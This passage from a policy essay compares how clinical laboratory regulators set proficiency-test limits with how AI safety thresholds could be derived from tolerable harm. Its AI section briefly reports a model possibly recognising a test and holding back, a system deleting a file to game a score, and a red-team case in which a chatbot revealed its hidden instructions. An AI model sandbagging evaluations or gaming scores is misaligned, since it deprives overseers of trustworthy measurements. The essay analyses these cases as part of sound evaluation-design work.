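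The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers obtain clearance, welcomes the idea because a study before launch covers one version of a device at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It acknowledges that the change would also save manufacturers money and time. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this exchange before but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring would need its own threshold, and WSGR describes repeat tests against predefined levels, on a schedule or whenever the underlying model changes. Reusing the levels from before launch would carry over any pass mark that was set too low.

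## Setting the level near current practice: US laboratory testing

Between 2019 and 2022, CMS revised the US acceptance limits, which about 36,000 laboratories have to meet, for the first time since 1992. It started with a need-based goal, using biological variation, and ended with largely practice-based limits, close to what laboratories could already do. CMS explained its choices in enough detail for an outsider to follow this change.

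### The limits of 1992

Under a 1967 law, some hospital and independent laboratories had to take proficiency tests. In 1988 Congress passed CLIA, which extended the requirement to every laboratory that performs nonwaived tests, including those in doctors' offices. The government published the acceptance limits in February 1992, and they applied to all these laboratories from 1994.

Many of the limits were percentages of the target value. Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* lists an old limit of 10 per cent for albumin, a blood protein, and 30 per cent for the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. The limit for glucose was 10 per cent or 6 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), whichever was more lenient. If the target was 40 mg/dL, 10 per cent was only 4 mg/dL, so a result could differ from the target by up to 6 mg/dL and still count as correct.

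Other limits depended on how much the laboratories disagreed with each other. A result counted as correct if it fell within a set number of standard deviations, often three, of the average for laboratories with similar equipment. If the standard deviation is 5 per cent, a three-standard-deviation limit is 15 per cent. If every laboratory improves and the standard deviation falls to 2 per cent, the limit narrows to 6 per cent and about as many results fail as before. The failure rate under such a limit is therefore almost no evidence of whether the group as a whole is accurate enough.

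CMS wanted to replace these moving limits with fixed ones. It pointed out that a moving limit is stricter for laboratories that use a precise instrument, and shifts by chance when the group is small. Fixed limits also make it harder for a laboratory to shop around for a lenient testing programme. After the revision, only the white blood cell differential (a count of each type of white cell) kept a limit in standard deviations, because CMS had no data on its biological variation.

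### From a biological goal to a miss rate

CMS proposed the new method in *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2019), which it developed with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They had no suitable studies of patient outcomes, so they started from biological variation. Because they could not know whether a doctor would use a given result for diagnosis or monitoring, they used published estimates of permitted total error that allow for both.

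Next, the agencies asked the organisers of testing programmes to regrade two years of old results, which covered 30 samples for each of 84 substances. The organisers applied two or three candidate limits to each substance and counted how many of the laboratories' answers would have been unacceptable under each limit.

The agencies then looked for a limit with a miss rate of 1 to 2 per cent, meaning 1 or 2 in 100 laboratories would give an unacceptable answer on a typical sample. Suppose biological variation gives a goal of 9 per cent for a substance, and laboratories' results scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 4 per cent. A limit of 8 per cent would produce a miss rate of about 4.6 per cent, a limit of 10 per cent about 1.2 per cent, and a limit of 12 per cent about 0.3 per cent. The 10 per cent limit fits the target miss rate, though it is looser than the biological goal.

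Finally, the agencies adjusted the limits for samples with very little of the substance, where a percentage limit can be unreasonably strict. They also ran another simulation to estimate how many laboratories would fail a whole round of testing. They warned that they could not predict this number precisely, because it depends on which samples an organiser chooses and because unacceptable answers are not spread randomly across laboratories.

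CMS took the target of 1 to 2 per cent from the miss rate that the programmes were already recording under the old limits. It therefore aimed to fail roughly the same share of answers as before, using narrower limits because laboratories had become more accurate. Its explanation contains no estimate of how many patients would be harmed at a miss rate of 2 per cent, or how many fewer would be harmed if a stricter limit raised the miss rate to 5 per cent.

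CMS could draw on published data on biological variation for 53 of the substances with percentage limits. For 34 of them, the proposed limit was at least as tight as the biological goal. For the other 19 it was looser, because CMS considered the biological goal "untenable" given the accuracy of current methods. These counts apply to the 2019 proposal, and CMS later changed some of the limits.

Where the biological goal is loose, a limit based entirely on current practice will usually be tighter than the goal, even if no one tried to make it so. We therefore can't conclude from the 34 that need decided most of the limits.

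CMS (2022) came close to saying this in the final rule. Some commenters objected that the estimates of biological variation were changing, and that some were too generous because they included the error of the laboratory methods used to obtain them. CMS replied that different estimates would not have changed its proposed limits, because it had tested every limit by simulation and dropped those that were too tight to be workable. If the biological estimates could change without affecting the limits, current practice determined the final limits. In the same reply, CMS called biological variation the only tenable approach to setting new limits. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless biological variation only supplied a starting point for the simulations.

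The biological goal was still useful because it made it possible to count the substances, 19 in all, for which laboratories' accuracy falls short of even an approximate measure of what patients need. A regulator that has to accept a threshold based on current practice can at least publish the one based on need beside it.

### What commenters objected to and what CMS changed

CMS received 107 comments on the proposal. Most commenters supported it in general, and those who objected to particular limits nearly always wanted them looser. Manufacturers and others warned that some existing instruments would not meet the new limits, and one commenter feared that rural clinics would lose access to rapid tests for heart attacks. CMS replied that manufacturers would have time to improve their tests, and that laboratories could switch to more accurate ones.

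The table shows some of the limits in dispute.

| Substance | 2019 proposal | What commenters wanted | 2022 final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar) | 10% | 6%, or 5% for some | 8% |
| LDL cholesterol | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Immunoglobulin A (an antibody) | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Immunoglobulin E (an antibody) | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Amylase (an enzyme) | 15% | Looser, with no figure given | 20% |
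| White blood cell count | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Troponin I (a sign of heart damage) | 0.9 ng/mL or 30%, whichever is greater | 40% in place of 30% | 0.9 ng/mL or 30%, whichever is greater |

CMS also added limits in concentration units for 13 substances, which makes grading more lenient when a sample contains very little of the substance.

CMS weighed need against current practice when it set the limit for LDL cholesterol. Commenters asked for 12 per cent because the National Cholesterol Education Program uses that figure as its accuracy target. CMS asked the testing programmes to simulate that limit, reviewed the results and kept its own limit of 20 per cent. If the target value is 130 mg/dL, any result from 104 to 156 counts as correct; the stricter limit would have allowed about 114 to 146. CMS doesn't explain in the final rule why patients could tolerate the wider range.

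Harm to patients had more influence on two other decisions. Before a blood transfusion, laboratories look for unexpected antibodies that could make the patient react to the donor's blood. CMS raised the pass mark for this test from 80 to 100 per cent, so a laboratory must now get all five samples right. One commenter objected that this would penalise laboratories using less sensitive but safe methods, and CMS answered that laboratories must find these antibodies to protect patients. For lead in blood, CMS halved the fixed part of the limit from 4 to 2 micrograms per decilitre, because small amounts matter in detecting childhood lead poisoning. It accepted that some laboratories might have to change their methods. These cases suggest that a regulator will depart from current practice when the harm is easy to describe and follows directly from the error.

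### Target values from peer groups

An acceptance limit is set around a target value, so its usefulness depends on how accurate that value is. Ideally, the target comes from a reference method, a slow but very accurate measurement used to check other methods. Most US programmes instead use the average result of a peer group of laboratories with similar instruments, methods or chemicals.

The usual reason for peer groups is that test samples differ slightly from patients' blood. Manufacturers process the samples to keep them stable, and this can make one instrument read high and another read low on them even if both are accurate on fresh blood. Chemists call this a matrix effect. If an instrument reads 12 per cent high only on the test samples, comparing its results with the true value would produce false fails.

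The peer average also hides errors that do affect patients. Suppose a sample's true value is 100 and the acceptance limit is 8 per cent. One manufacturer's instrument reads 12 per cent high on everything, including patients' blood, so the laboratories using it average 112. The acceptable range for that group is about 103 to 121. Laboratories with typical results pass, although they are giving patients wrong results. A laboratory that noticed the fault and corrected its instrument would report 100 and fail.

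The old rules guarded against this by allowing a programme to use peer groups only if it had no reference method, or if a scientific study had shown that an instrument's bias on the test material did not occur with patients' specimens. CMS acknowledged that programmes had typically skipped these studies because they are expensive and slow. The final rule allows peer groups without such evidence, and CMS expected no change in how programmes set their targets. CMS also admitted that routine peer grouping had made the 1992 limits more tolerant than they would have been with a reference method or an overall average.

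CMS refused to let programmes form peer groups by reagent lot (a single manufactured batch of the chemicals used in a test). It reasoned that a faulty batch would be harder to detect if its users were compared only with each other. The same reasoning applies to a faulty instrument model, but CMS still allows programmes to group by instrument model. This weakness hid the drift in total protein results in Spain.

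### Three limits for haemoglobin A1c

The haemoglobin A1c test measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in a person's red blood cells, which reflects their average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Few laboratories ran the test when the government wrote the 1992 rules, so until the revision it had no federal limit and each testing programme chose its own.

The American Proficiency Institute, which mainly serves doctors' offices and small hospitals, accepted results within three standard deviations or 20 per cent (*2025 CLIA Changes*). The College of American Pathologists was much stricter. Genzen and Sacks (2024), who sit on its chemistry committee, report that the College stopped using peer groups for this test in 2007. It began sending out whole blood and comparing the results with a reference method. The limit was 15 per cent at first, then 12 per cent in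 2008, 10 per cent in 2009 and 6 per cent by 2014. More than 95 per cent of participants pass at 6 per cent.

Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at a result of 6.5% or above and consider anything below 5.7% normal. The results are percentages, so an acceptance limit is a percentage of a percentage. The table applies the different limits to a sample with a target value of 6.5%.

| Acceptance limit | Results that count as correct |
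|---|---|
| 6% | 6.1 to 6.9 |
| 8% | 6.0 to 7.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 to 7.8 |

Under the 20 per cent limit, a laboratory could report a normal 5.2 for someone at the threshold for diabetes and get full marks. The two stricter limits rule that out but still allow results on both sides of the threshold.

CMS first proposed a limit of 10 per cent. Diabetes and medical organisations objected that laboratories were already doing better, and some commenters feared that manufacturers would let their tests deteriorate. CMS answered that one limit had to work for every programme, including those whose processed samples are subject to matrix effects. In its first simulations, laboratories using such samples had done poorly with any limit below 10 per cent. CMS asked the programmes to run the simulations again with limits of 5, 6, 8 and 10 per cent, found that performance had improved, and settled on 8 per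 cent.

Both sides argued mainly from current practice. The professional organisations could point to a programme in which nearly every laboratory met the 6 per cent limit, while CMS could point to programmes in which too many would fail it. The College's history suggests that a practice-based threshold can come close to a need-based one if the organiser measures against true values and keeps tightening the limit. That takes continued effort, which the College made without any federal requirement.

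The effect of the new limit depended on which limit a laboratory had been held to before. The limit became much tighter for customers of the American Proficiency Institute. MLO's *Have you heard about the (other) major regulatory change this year?* (2024), an article in a trade magazine for laboratory staff, noted that participants in the College's programme might find the federal test easier than the one they were used to.

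The College responded by grading each result twice, at 8 per cent for the regulator and at 6 per cent for the laboratory's information. Laboratories that the College accredits and that use its main survey must show that they pass at 6 per cent and document corrective action for any result outside that limit, according to *New CMS Rule*, a notice updated in August 2026 by NGSP, the standardisation programme for this test. If one of these laboratories reports a result with a 7 per cent error, the result is within the regulator's limit but the laboratory must still document corrective action.

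### What a high pass rate can show

If a regulator chooses a limit because 98 or 99 per cent of answers fall within it, the resulting high pass rate is not evidence that laboratories are good enough. In the earlier example, results have a standard deviation of 4 per cent, so a limit of about 9.7 per cent would give a miss rate of 1.5 per cent. If laboratories were twice as inaccurate, the same procedure would produce a limit of about 19.5 per cent. The miss rate, and therefore the published pass rate, would be unchanged, although patients would be much worse off.

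The limit can still identify unusually inaccurate laboratories. Suppose one laboratory has the same random scatter as the others but also reads 8 per cent too high. With the limit at 9.7 per cent, about a third of its answers would be unacceptable, compared with 1.5 per cent for a typical laboratory. CMS describes the purpose of its limits similarly, as identifying laboratories "that are not providing results as accurate as their peers". It warned laboratories and manufacturers not to use the limits as accuracy goals, which it thinks should come from clinical needs and the performance stated in a test's approved labelling.

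A fixed limit also becomes more informative with time, because a change in the miss rate shows that something else has changed, such as the laboratories' accuracy, the samples or the mix of participants. A limit of three standard deviations lacks this advantage because it moves with the results.

Finding outliers protects patients only if the typical laboratory is already good enough. Clinical chemists can check that separately with reference methods and whole blood, as the College does for haemoglobin A1c. Regulators of AI evaluators are less able to make such a check. If the typical evaluator finds only half of the dangerous abilities in a set of known-answer tests, a threshold that fails the worst 2 per cent of evaluators will approve many that miss half. CMS also had two years of graded answers from many laboratories to test its limits on. AI evaluators do not yet have a comparable record,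 so a regulator copying the method would first have to run the tests for a while without a pass mark.

### Whether the old limits had become a rubber stamp

In the MLO article, Sten Westgard argued that instruments had improved so much since 1992 that the old proficiency tests had become almost a formality, which laboratories assumed they would pass. He works for a company that sells quality-control services, so he has some interest in laboratories worrying about the new limits, but CMS also said that the old limits needed updating because methods had become more accurate.

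Failures were common under the old limits at first. According to CMS, only 69.4 per cent of the scores from 1995, the first year with complete data, showed no failures. Edson (2005), in *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States*, compared failure rates among the American Proficiency Institute's customers in 1994 and 2004. Failures for cholesterol fell from nearly 19 to 3.2 per cent, and failures to identify positive urine cultures fell from 35 to 7.3 per cent. Some laboratories still failed in 2012, when unsuccessful proficiency testing was the second most common of the more serious citations from CMS inspectors, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*. That ranking does not show what share of laboratories failed.

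The broadest evidence comes from Howerton, Krolak and colleagues (2010), who studied results that laboratories reported to CMS from 1994 to 2006. According to CMS's summary of the study, performance improved somewhat for almost every substance examined, and improved more in laboratories that were not required to take proficiency tests before CLIA. CMS adds that failure rates are now roughly the same in all types of laboratory.

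Comparing the two groups is useful because all the laboratories could buy the same new instruments. If better technology were the only cause, the laboratories already under the 1967 law might have improved about as much as the newcomers. But the newcomers had more room to improve because they started from a lower level, and they may also have been replacing older equipment. CLIA introduced other requirements at about the same time, including inspections and rules on staff and quality control, so the study cannot separate the effect of proficiency testing from that of the rest of the law.

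Some of the improvement may not reflect more accurate results for patients. CMS lists growing familiarity with the test samples among the likely causes, since a laboratory that learns to prepare the samples properly and fill in the form correctly will fail less often. Laboratories that did badly may also have stopped offering a test or switched to a simple, exempt one, which would raise the average without improving any laboratory.

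Some direct evidence indicates that failures lead to repairs. Westgard quotes a study by the College of American Pathologists in which laboratory directors investigated repeated unacceptable results. Half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with instruments or methods, and only 4.4 per cent of the failures were blamed on the format or materials of the test. In a 1994 study from Wisconsin, laboratories tended to do better after an unsatisfactory result. This is weaker evidence, because a laboratory that fails partly through bad luck will usually do better next time even if it changes nothing.

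Westgard's criticism and the study by Howerton and colleagues are compatible, since they mostly concern different periods. The improvement the study recorded up to 2006 is a large part of why the same limits later became so easy to pass. The evidence reasonably supports the view that compulsory testing improved the weakest laboratories, but it does not show that the 1992 limits, or their replacements, are set where patients need them. Failure rates could fall from 19 to 3 per cent whether the limit was far too loose or stricter than anybody needed.

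### Results since January 2025

The new limits took legal effect in July 2024, and testing programmes have graded by them since January 1, 2025. CMS expected few additional failures. Westgard predicted more failures for laboratories that use poor instruments and almost none for the rest.

His prediction rests on sigma, the measure from the previous section, and he considers failures more likely at a sigma of 2.3 or below. According to Westgard's comparison of the old and new limits, the limit for albumin narrowed from 10 to 8 per cent. For a laboratory with a bias of 2 per cent and an imprecision of 3 per cent, this change lowers sigma from 2.7 to 2.0 and raises the expected miss rate from about 0.4 per cent to 2.3 per cent. The laboratory's work is no worse than before, and it will still pass most rounds, but unacceptable answers will no longer be rare.

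There appear to be no official national failure rates under the new limits so far, so it is difficult to tell whether CMS or Westgard was closer to the truth. The available evidence is anecdotal. Martuch's post *New CLIA 4% PT acceptable criteria for hemoglobin*, on a forum for staff who run tests outside the main laboratory, described unacceptable haemoglobin results in the first two rounds of the year, after none the year before. The American Proficiency Institute told her it was seeing more haemoglobin failures under the 4 per cent limit. Another user reported three unacceptable results with the same model of analyser in the College's programme.

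Martuch's analyser had passed its internal checks, and its results on whole blood agreed acceptably with those from the hospital's main laboratory. Its failures on the test material could be false fails, if the analyser reacts differently to that material than to patients' blood. But she did not say how close the agreement had to be, so they could also be real errors that the old limit was too wide to catch.

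## Deriving a threshold for AI systems from tolerable harm

CMS could start from published estimates of biological variation and check its limits against two years of graded results, but an AI regulator has neither. The closest equivalent to medical usefulness criteria is an estimate of the harm people could do with an AI system, and the regulator has to work back from that harm to a test score.

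### From a tolerated harm to a failure rate

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls the starting point a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to once in 114,155 aircraft years. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

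It takes four steps to get from such a limit to a pass threshold for an AI system:

1. Choose a harm and the highest yearly chance of it that society will tolerate.
2. Describe a threat scenario, including who would misuse the system, against whom, and what they would have to do to succeed.
3. Work out how capable the system could be, or how often its safeguards could fail, before the scenario became more likely than the tolerated chance.
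4. Find a test, and a score on that test, that shows which side of this level the system is on.

The arithmetic is easiest for a safeguard. In this example, all the numbers are invented. People make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get a system's help with a dangerous project. An attempt succeeds if the safeguard fails, and 1 in 100,000 successful attempts ends in severe harm. The regulator tolerates a yearly chance of severe harm of 1 in 1,000. Then:

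- permitted failure rate = tolerated yearly chance ÷ (attempts per year × chance of severe harm per successful attempt)

The safeguard's highest tolerable failure rate is 0.001 ÷ (10,000 × 0.00001), or 1 per cent. With no safeguard, severe harm would happen about once every ten years, so the safeguard has to stop 99 attempts in 100 to reduce this to the tolerable rate of once every 1,000 years.

Now suppose the safeguards on the best current systems fail 5 per cent of the time. A regulator that set the threshold at current practice would pass those systems and accept a 1 in 200 chance of severe harm each year, five times the tolerated level.

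The threshold depends on the number of attempts and the chance of harm, and nobody knows either very precisely. In the table, both inputs are varied tenfold.

| Invented inputs | Permitted failure rate | Risk if the safeguard fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 5 times the tolerated level |
| 100,000 attempts | 0.1% | 50 times |
| 1,000 attempts | 10% | Half |
| Chance of harm 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 50 times |
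| Chance of harm 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | Half |
| Both inputs ten times higher | 0.01% | 500 times |
| Both inputs ten times lower | 100% | One twentieth |

A tenfold error in one input is enough to change the assessment of a safeguard from far too weak to twice as good as it needs to be. If both inputs are ten times too high, the system needs no safeguard.

The threshold also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the 10,000 attempts are people who can each try ten different wordings, a safeguard that fails on 1 per cent of wordings will let through nearly 10 per cent of the people, assuming each try is independent. To let through only 1 per cent of people, the safeguard could fail on only about 0.1 per cent of wordings. The regulator also has to decide whether the tolerated chance applies to each system or to all of them together. Ten systems that each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 together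 carry a risk of about 1 in 100.

### The evidence for each link

The tolerated level of harm is a value judgement, so no experiment can determine it. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to consider the cost of precautions, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make this judgement. Companies already make it implicitly whenever they release a system, because any release means accepting some risk.

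For the threat scenario, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI estimate four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, and again for one in which they have a system of a given ability. The difference in harm between the two worlds is the harm that the system adds. The formula above doesn't subtract the harm that would happen without the system, so it counts people who would have succeeded anyway.

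Past incidents are the best evidence for the number of attackers and attempts, but they are plentiful for cybercrime and almost absent for biological attacks. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible cyber scenarios, so Murray and colleagues keep a small set of plausible ones, most of which have precedents. The estimate excludes harm from the scenarios they leave out, which makes the resulting threshold more lenient than it should be.

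The link between ability and harm depends mostly on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) by difficulty and choose about five of them. They then ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one a system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten, and to estimate how likely it is that a particular criminal group with this system could write a particular kind of malware. As in many Angoff panels, the experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them. They also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible. A computer simulation then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range of possible yearly harm.

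Murray and colleagues checked that reviewers were paying attention by altering three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This result is mildly reassuring, but the check involved one person, and noticing a falsified number is easier than confirming that the other nine are right.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using both human experts and AI models simulating experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human panel covered only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The companion paper also relied on two benchmarks. AI systems now solve about 93 per cent of one of them, Cybench, so it can no longer distinguish a dangerous system from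 a moderately capable one.

That problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could barely distinguish the leading systems any more. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A regulator who does everything else well could still attach the threshold to a score whose margin of error nobody has measured.

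*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) says that a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts should be able to agree, once they have the results, on whether a system has crossed it. The paper also gives an example of a meaningless score. An AI system that had to produce output identical to a file's contents deleted the file, produced nothing, and received a nearly perfect score.

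Even a sound test may be informative only when a system fails it. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written before 2025, observed that an AI system that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A system can know a lot of virology and still be unable to teach a beginner how to handle a pipette. Such a test suits an audit that only needs to clear weak systems. It is much less helpful once systems pass, because the regulator must then justify expensive safeguards with evidence many people will find unconvincing.

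### Whether to set the level of risk directly

Instead of setting a capability threshold, a regulator could require each developer to show that its system's estimated risk is below the limit. Koessler and colleagues call this approach more principled, since capabilities matter only because of the harm they can cause. It also makes different dangers comparable. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and persuasion without estimating the harm from either may unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from one than from the other.

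Fixing the level in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. A risk limit leaves the choice of precautions open, which is useful when better ones may appear next year. Koessler and colleagues add that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause great harm, and seldom ask how likely that harm is. This can make their capability thresholds too strict, for example if attackers cannot get access to the system.

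The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. A general-purpose system has too many possible misuses for anyone to list, and most of them have never happened. A limit on estimated risk also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. In the worked example, a developer whose safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time could meet the limit without improving it by persuading the regulator that there are 2,000 attempts a year instead of 10,000, which raises the permitted failure rate to 5 per cent. An auditor could check the failure rate in a laboratory, but could hardly disprove the estimated number of attempts.

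Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. Gekker and colleagues agree, because they want experts to air their disagreements while designing the test. Arguing after the results are in is far more damaging, since by then everyone knows which answer would stop a release.

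Murray and colleagues have more confidence in the estimates. They think ranges and simulation can show with 90 per cent confidence, for instance, that a system with a certain score will cause more than $1 billion in expected yearly damage. The disagreement is partly about what the ranges contain, because a simulation includes only the uncertainty that the experts admit to, so it misses any attack that none of them thought of. Insurers and nuclear engineers have the same difficulty, but they can compare at least some of their predictions with events.

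### The thresholds that people have proposed

Gekker and colleagues work through most of this derivation in their running example. A decision maker is deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker is worried about insiders, meaning developers who work at these facilities and have no security training. They can already program and have access to the network, so the ability they would need from the system is moving from one computer to others and doing damage there. The system reaches the threshold if it can write code to do this, for example by wiping a server, 10 per cent of the time.

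Gekker and colleagues give a reason for every step except the 10 per cent figure. Whether that figure is strict depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An insider who can try ten times unnoticed would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the chance stays near 10 per cent. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing the code against the security products that the facilities use, which would help to settle this.

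Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for hacking that would apply to every company. The test is a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), because systems get further when they can work for longer. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its system's rate of complete attacks was distinguishable from zero.

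The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. One lucky run can still decide it, because with the chosen method the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. A lucky run also becomes more likely as the number of runs increases. A system that completes 2 per cent of its attacks would cross the floor about 18 per cent of the time in a test of 10 runs, and about 87 per cent of the time in a test of 100.

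Anterola and colleagues justify the floor on the grounds that AI systems had only recently started to complete the attack. No system released before 2026 completed it. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed none of its ten runs, while in April GPT-5.5 completed two and Claude Mythos Preview six. They also argue that a threshold between none and some is harder to dispute than one at 5 per cent, because someone would have to defend the choice of 5 per cent.

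The paper also estimates the harm in dollars, but says the floor would stand even if those figures changed. So although it treats expected harm as the basis for thresholds on misuse, it does not derive the hacking floor from a tolerated level of harm. The floor would be the same if the first complete attack had come when systems were still harmless, or long after they had become dangerous. It is still a sensible point at which to raise an alarm, and it would have made a difference in April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking.

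For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can set a floor yet. They would like to base one on how much an AI system raises the chance of completing every stage of an attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it, but hardly any modern attacks exist from which to estimate that chance. Existing tests also mostly cover knowledge and planning, whereas the main obstacles are obtaining materials, preparing the agent and spreading it. If those stages stay very difficult, even a large improvement in planning may barely change the overall chance of success.

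The table lists the two floors that Anterola and colleagues were able to propose, along with some of the numbers that developers themselves report.

| Test | Mark or comparison | Result | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early study of help with biological threats | 8 out of 10 from an expert grader | Not applicable | Its authors described the number as fairly arbitrary, according to Planned Obsolescence |
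| Anthropic's trial of help with a biological protocol | Twice the score without the AI system | 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic fixed the mark in advance; Anterola and colleagues give no derivation |
| Virology troubleshooting test | Experts score about 22% | About 52% for GPT-5.5 | Comparison with specialists |
| Anthropic's test of biological sequence design | Human participants | Mythos Preview beat at least 75% of them | Anthropic calls it an early sign, necessary but not sufficient |
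| Proposed hacking floor | One complete attack | 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview | First successes in 2026 |
| Proposed floor for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress five times faster than the trend for three months | None given | The common ground in three companies' policies |

An uplift ratio such as Anthropic's divides people's scores with the AI system's help by their scores without it. The ratio alone does not show how close anyone is to a weapon. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent and a rise from 40 to 80 per cent both give a ratio of 2, but the second is far more alarming. The trials were also small, and their results had no confidence intervals. Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, and graders then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues think these differences could be noise, or that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the test and held back.

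Even a better trial would not settle where to set the threshold. A Planned Obsolescence post described a hypothetical trial in which non-experts would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory to make a fairly harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. The post raised the question of whether a 5 per cent success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50 per cent. The answer depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do, the same two inputs that caused trouble in the worked example.

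Anthropic's policy of April 2026 no longer specifies which test results would count as crossing its biological thresholds. It instead calls for a compelling argument that the system does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm. Such an argument may be more honest than an arbitrary number, but an outside auditor will find it harder to check.

### "State of the art" and acceptable risk in EU law

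The EU AI Act contains both kinds of wording. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk from a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, be "judged to be acceptable", which expresses a need but doesn't set a number. Article 8 refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 also uses the phrase "state of the art", and the Act calls for measures in the code of practice to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

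Companies that sign the code write their own acceptance criteria. They divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and explain which tiers they would accept and with what safety margin. A company could derive its tiers from an estimate of harm, but it could also base them on what its competitors have published.

"State of the art" is ambiguous as well. Suppose five developers' safeguards fail 2, 3, 6, 9 and 20 per cent of the time. The phrase could mean the best result, 2 per cent, or a result most of the industry would recognise as good, perhaps 6 per cent. If the tolerable failure rate is 1 per cent, both readings are too lenient.

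Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn the wording on high-risk systems into a formula for software that checks compliance automatically:

- pass threshold = the higher of (a) the floor and (b) the provider's claimed baseline minus the tolerated drop

The score is the share of attacks a system withstands. The floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark, or an official European standard once there is one. The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its technical documents. If the floor is 90 per cent, the claim is 97 per cent and the tolerated drop is 2 points, the system has to withstand 95 per cent of attacks.

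The formula is good at detecting decline. A system that withstood 97 per cent of attacks at launch and now withstands 93 per cent would fail, even though it is still above the floor. Paul and Nandy also record where each number came from, so an assessor can dispute it. In one of their two case studies, a financial advice chatbot failed because 8 per cent of 200 attacks got it to give prohibited advice and 23 per cent got it to reveal its hidden instructions. They do not state the threshold.

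But a provider can lower its threshold by claiming less. A second provider that claims 91 per cent has a threshold of 90 per cent, so a system that withstands 94 per cent of attacks would pass if it came from the second provider but fail if it came from the first. The formula also doesn't account for harm, because the floor and the baseline both describe what providers already do. A regulator could change this by basing the floor on an estimate of harm. In the worked example, the floor would be 99 per cent, and the provider's claim would matter only if it was higher.

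### Comparison with a competent human

Rules for automated vehicles use a different reference group. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The principles must also aim for safer roads overall than there would be without these vehicles.

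A threshold based on how safely people drive is still practice-based, but it is a fairly good one. Millions of people drive, and their performance does not depend on what a car manufacturer decides to build. Accident records show how much harm they cause, in the same units as the harm from automated vehicles. The public has long lived with that level of harm, although people may reasonably expect a machine to drive more safely than a person.

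The human comparison works less well for dangerous abilities. AI systems score more than twice as well as experts on the virology test, yet Anterola and colleagues treat this only as a precondition for concern, because an attack would require many skills besides troubleshooting. Conversely, a system that only equals an expert could be much more dangerous than the expert. Experts are few, and nearly all of them would refuse to help a terrorist, but a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI system, and anyone who gets past the safeguards can use one.

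### A reference group of a few developers

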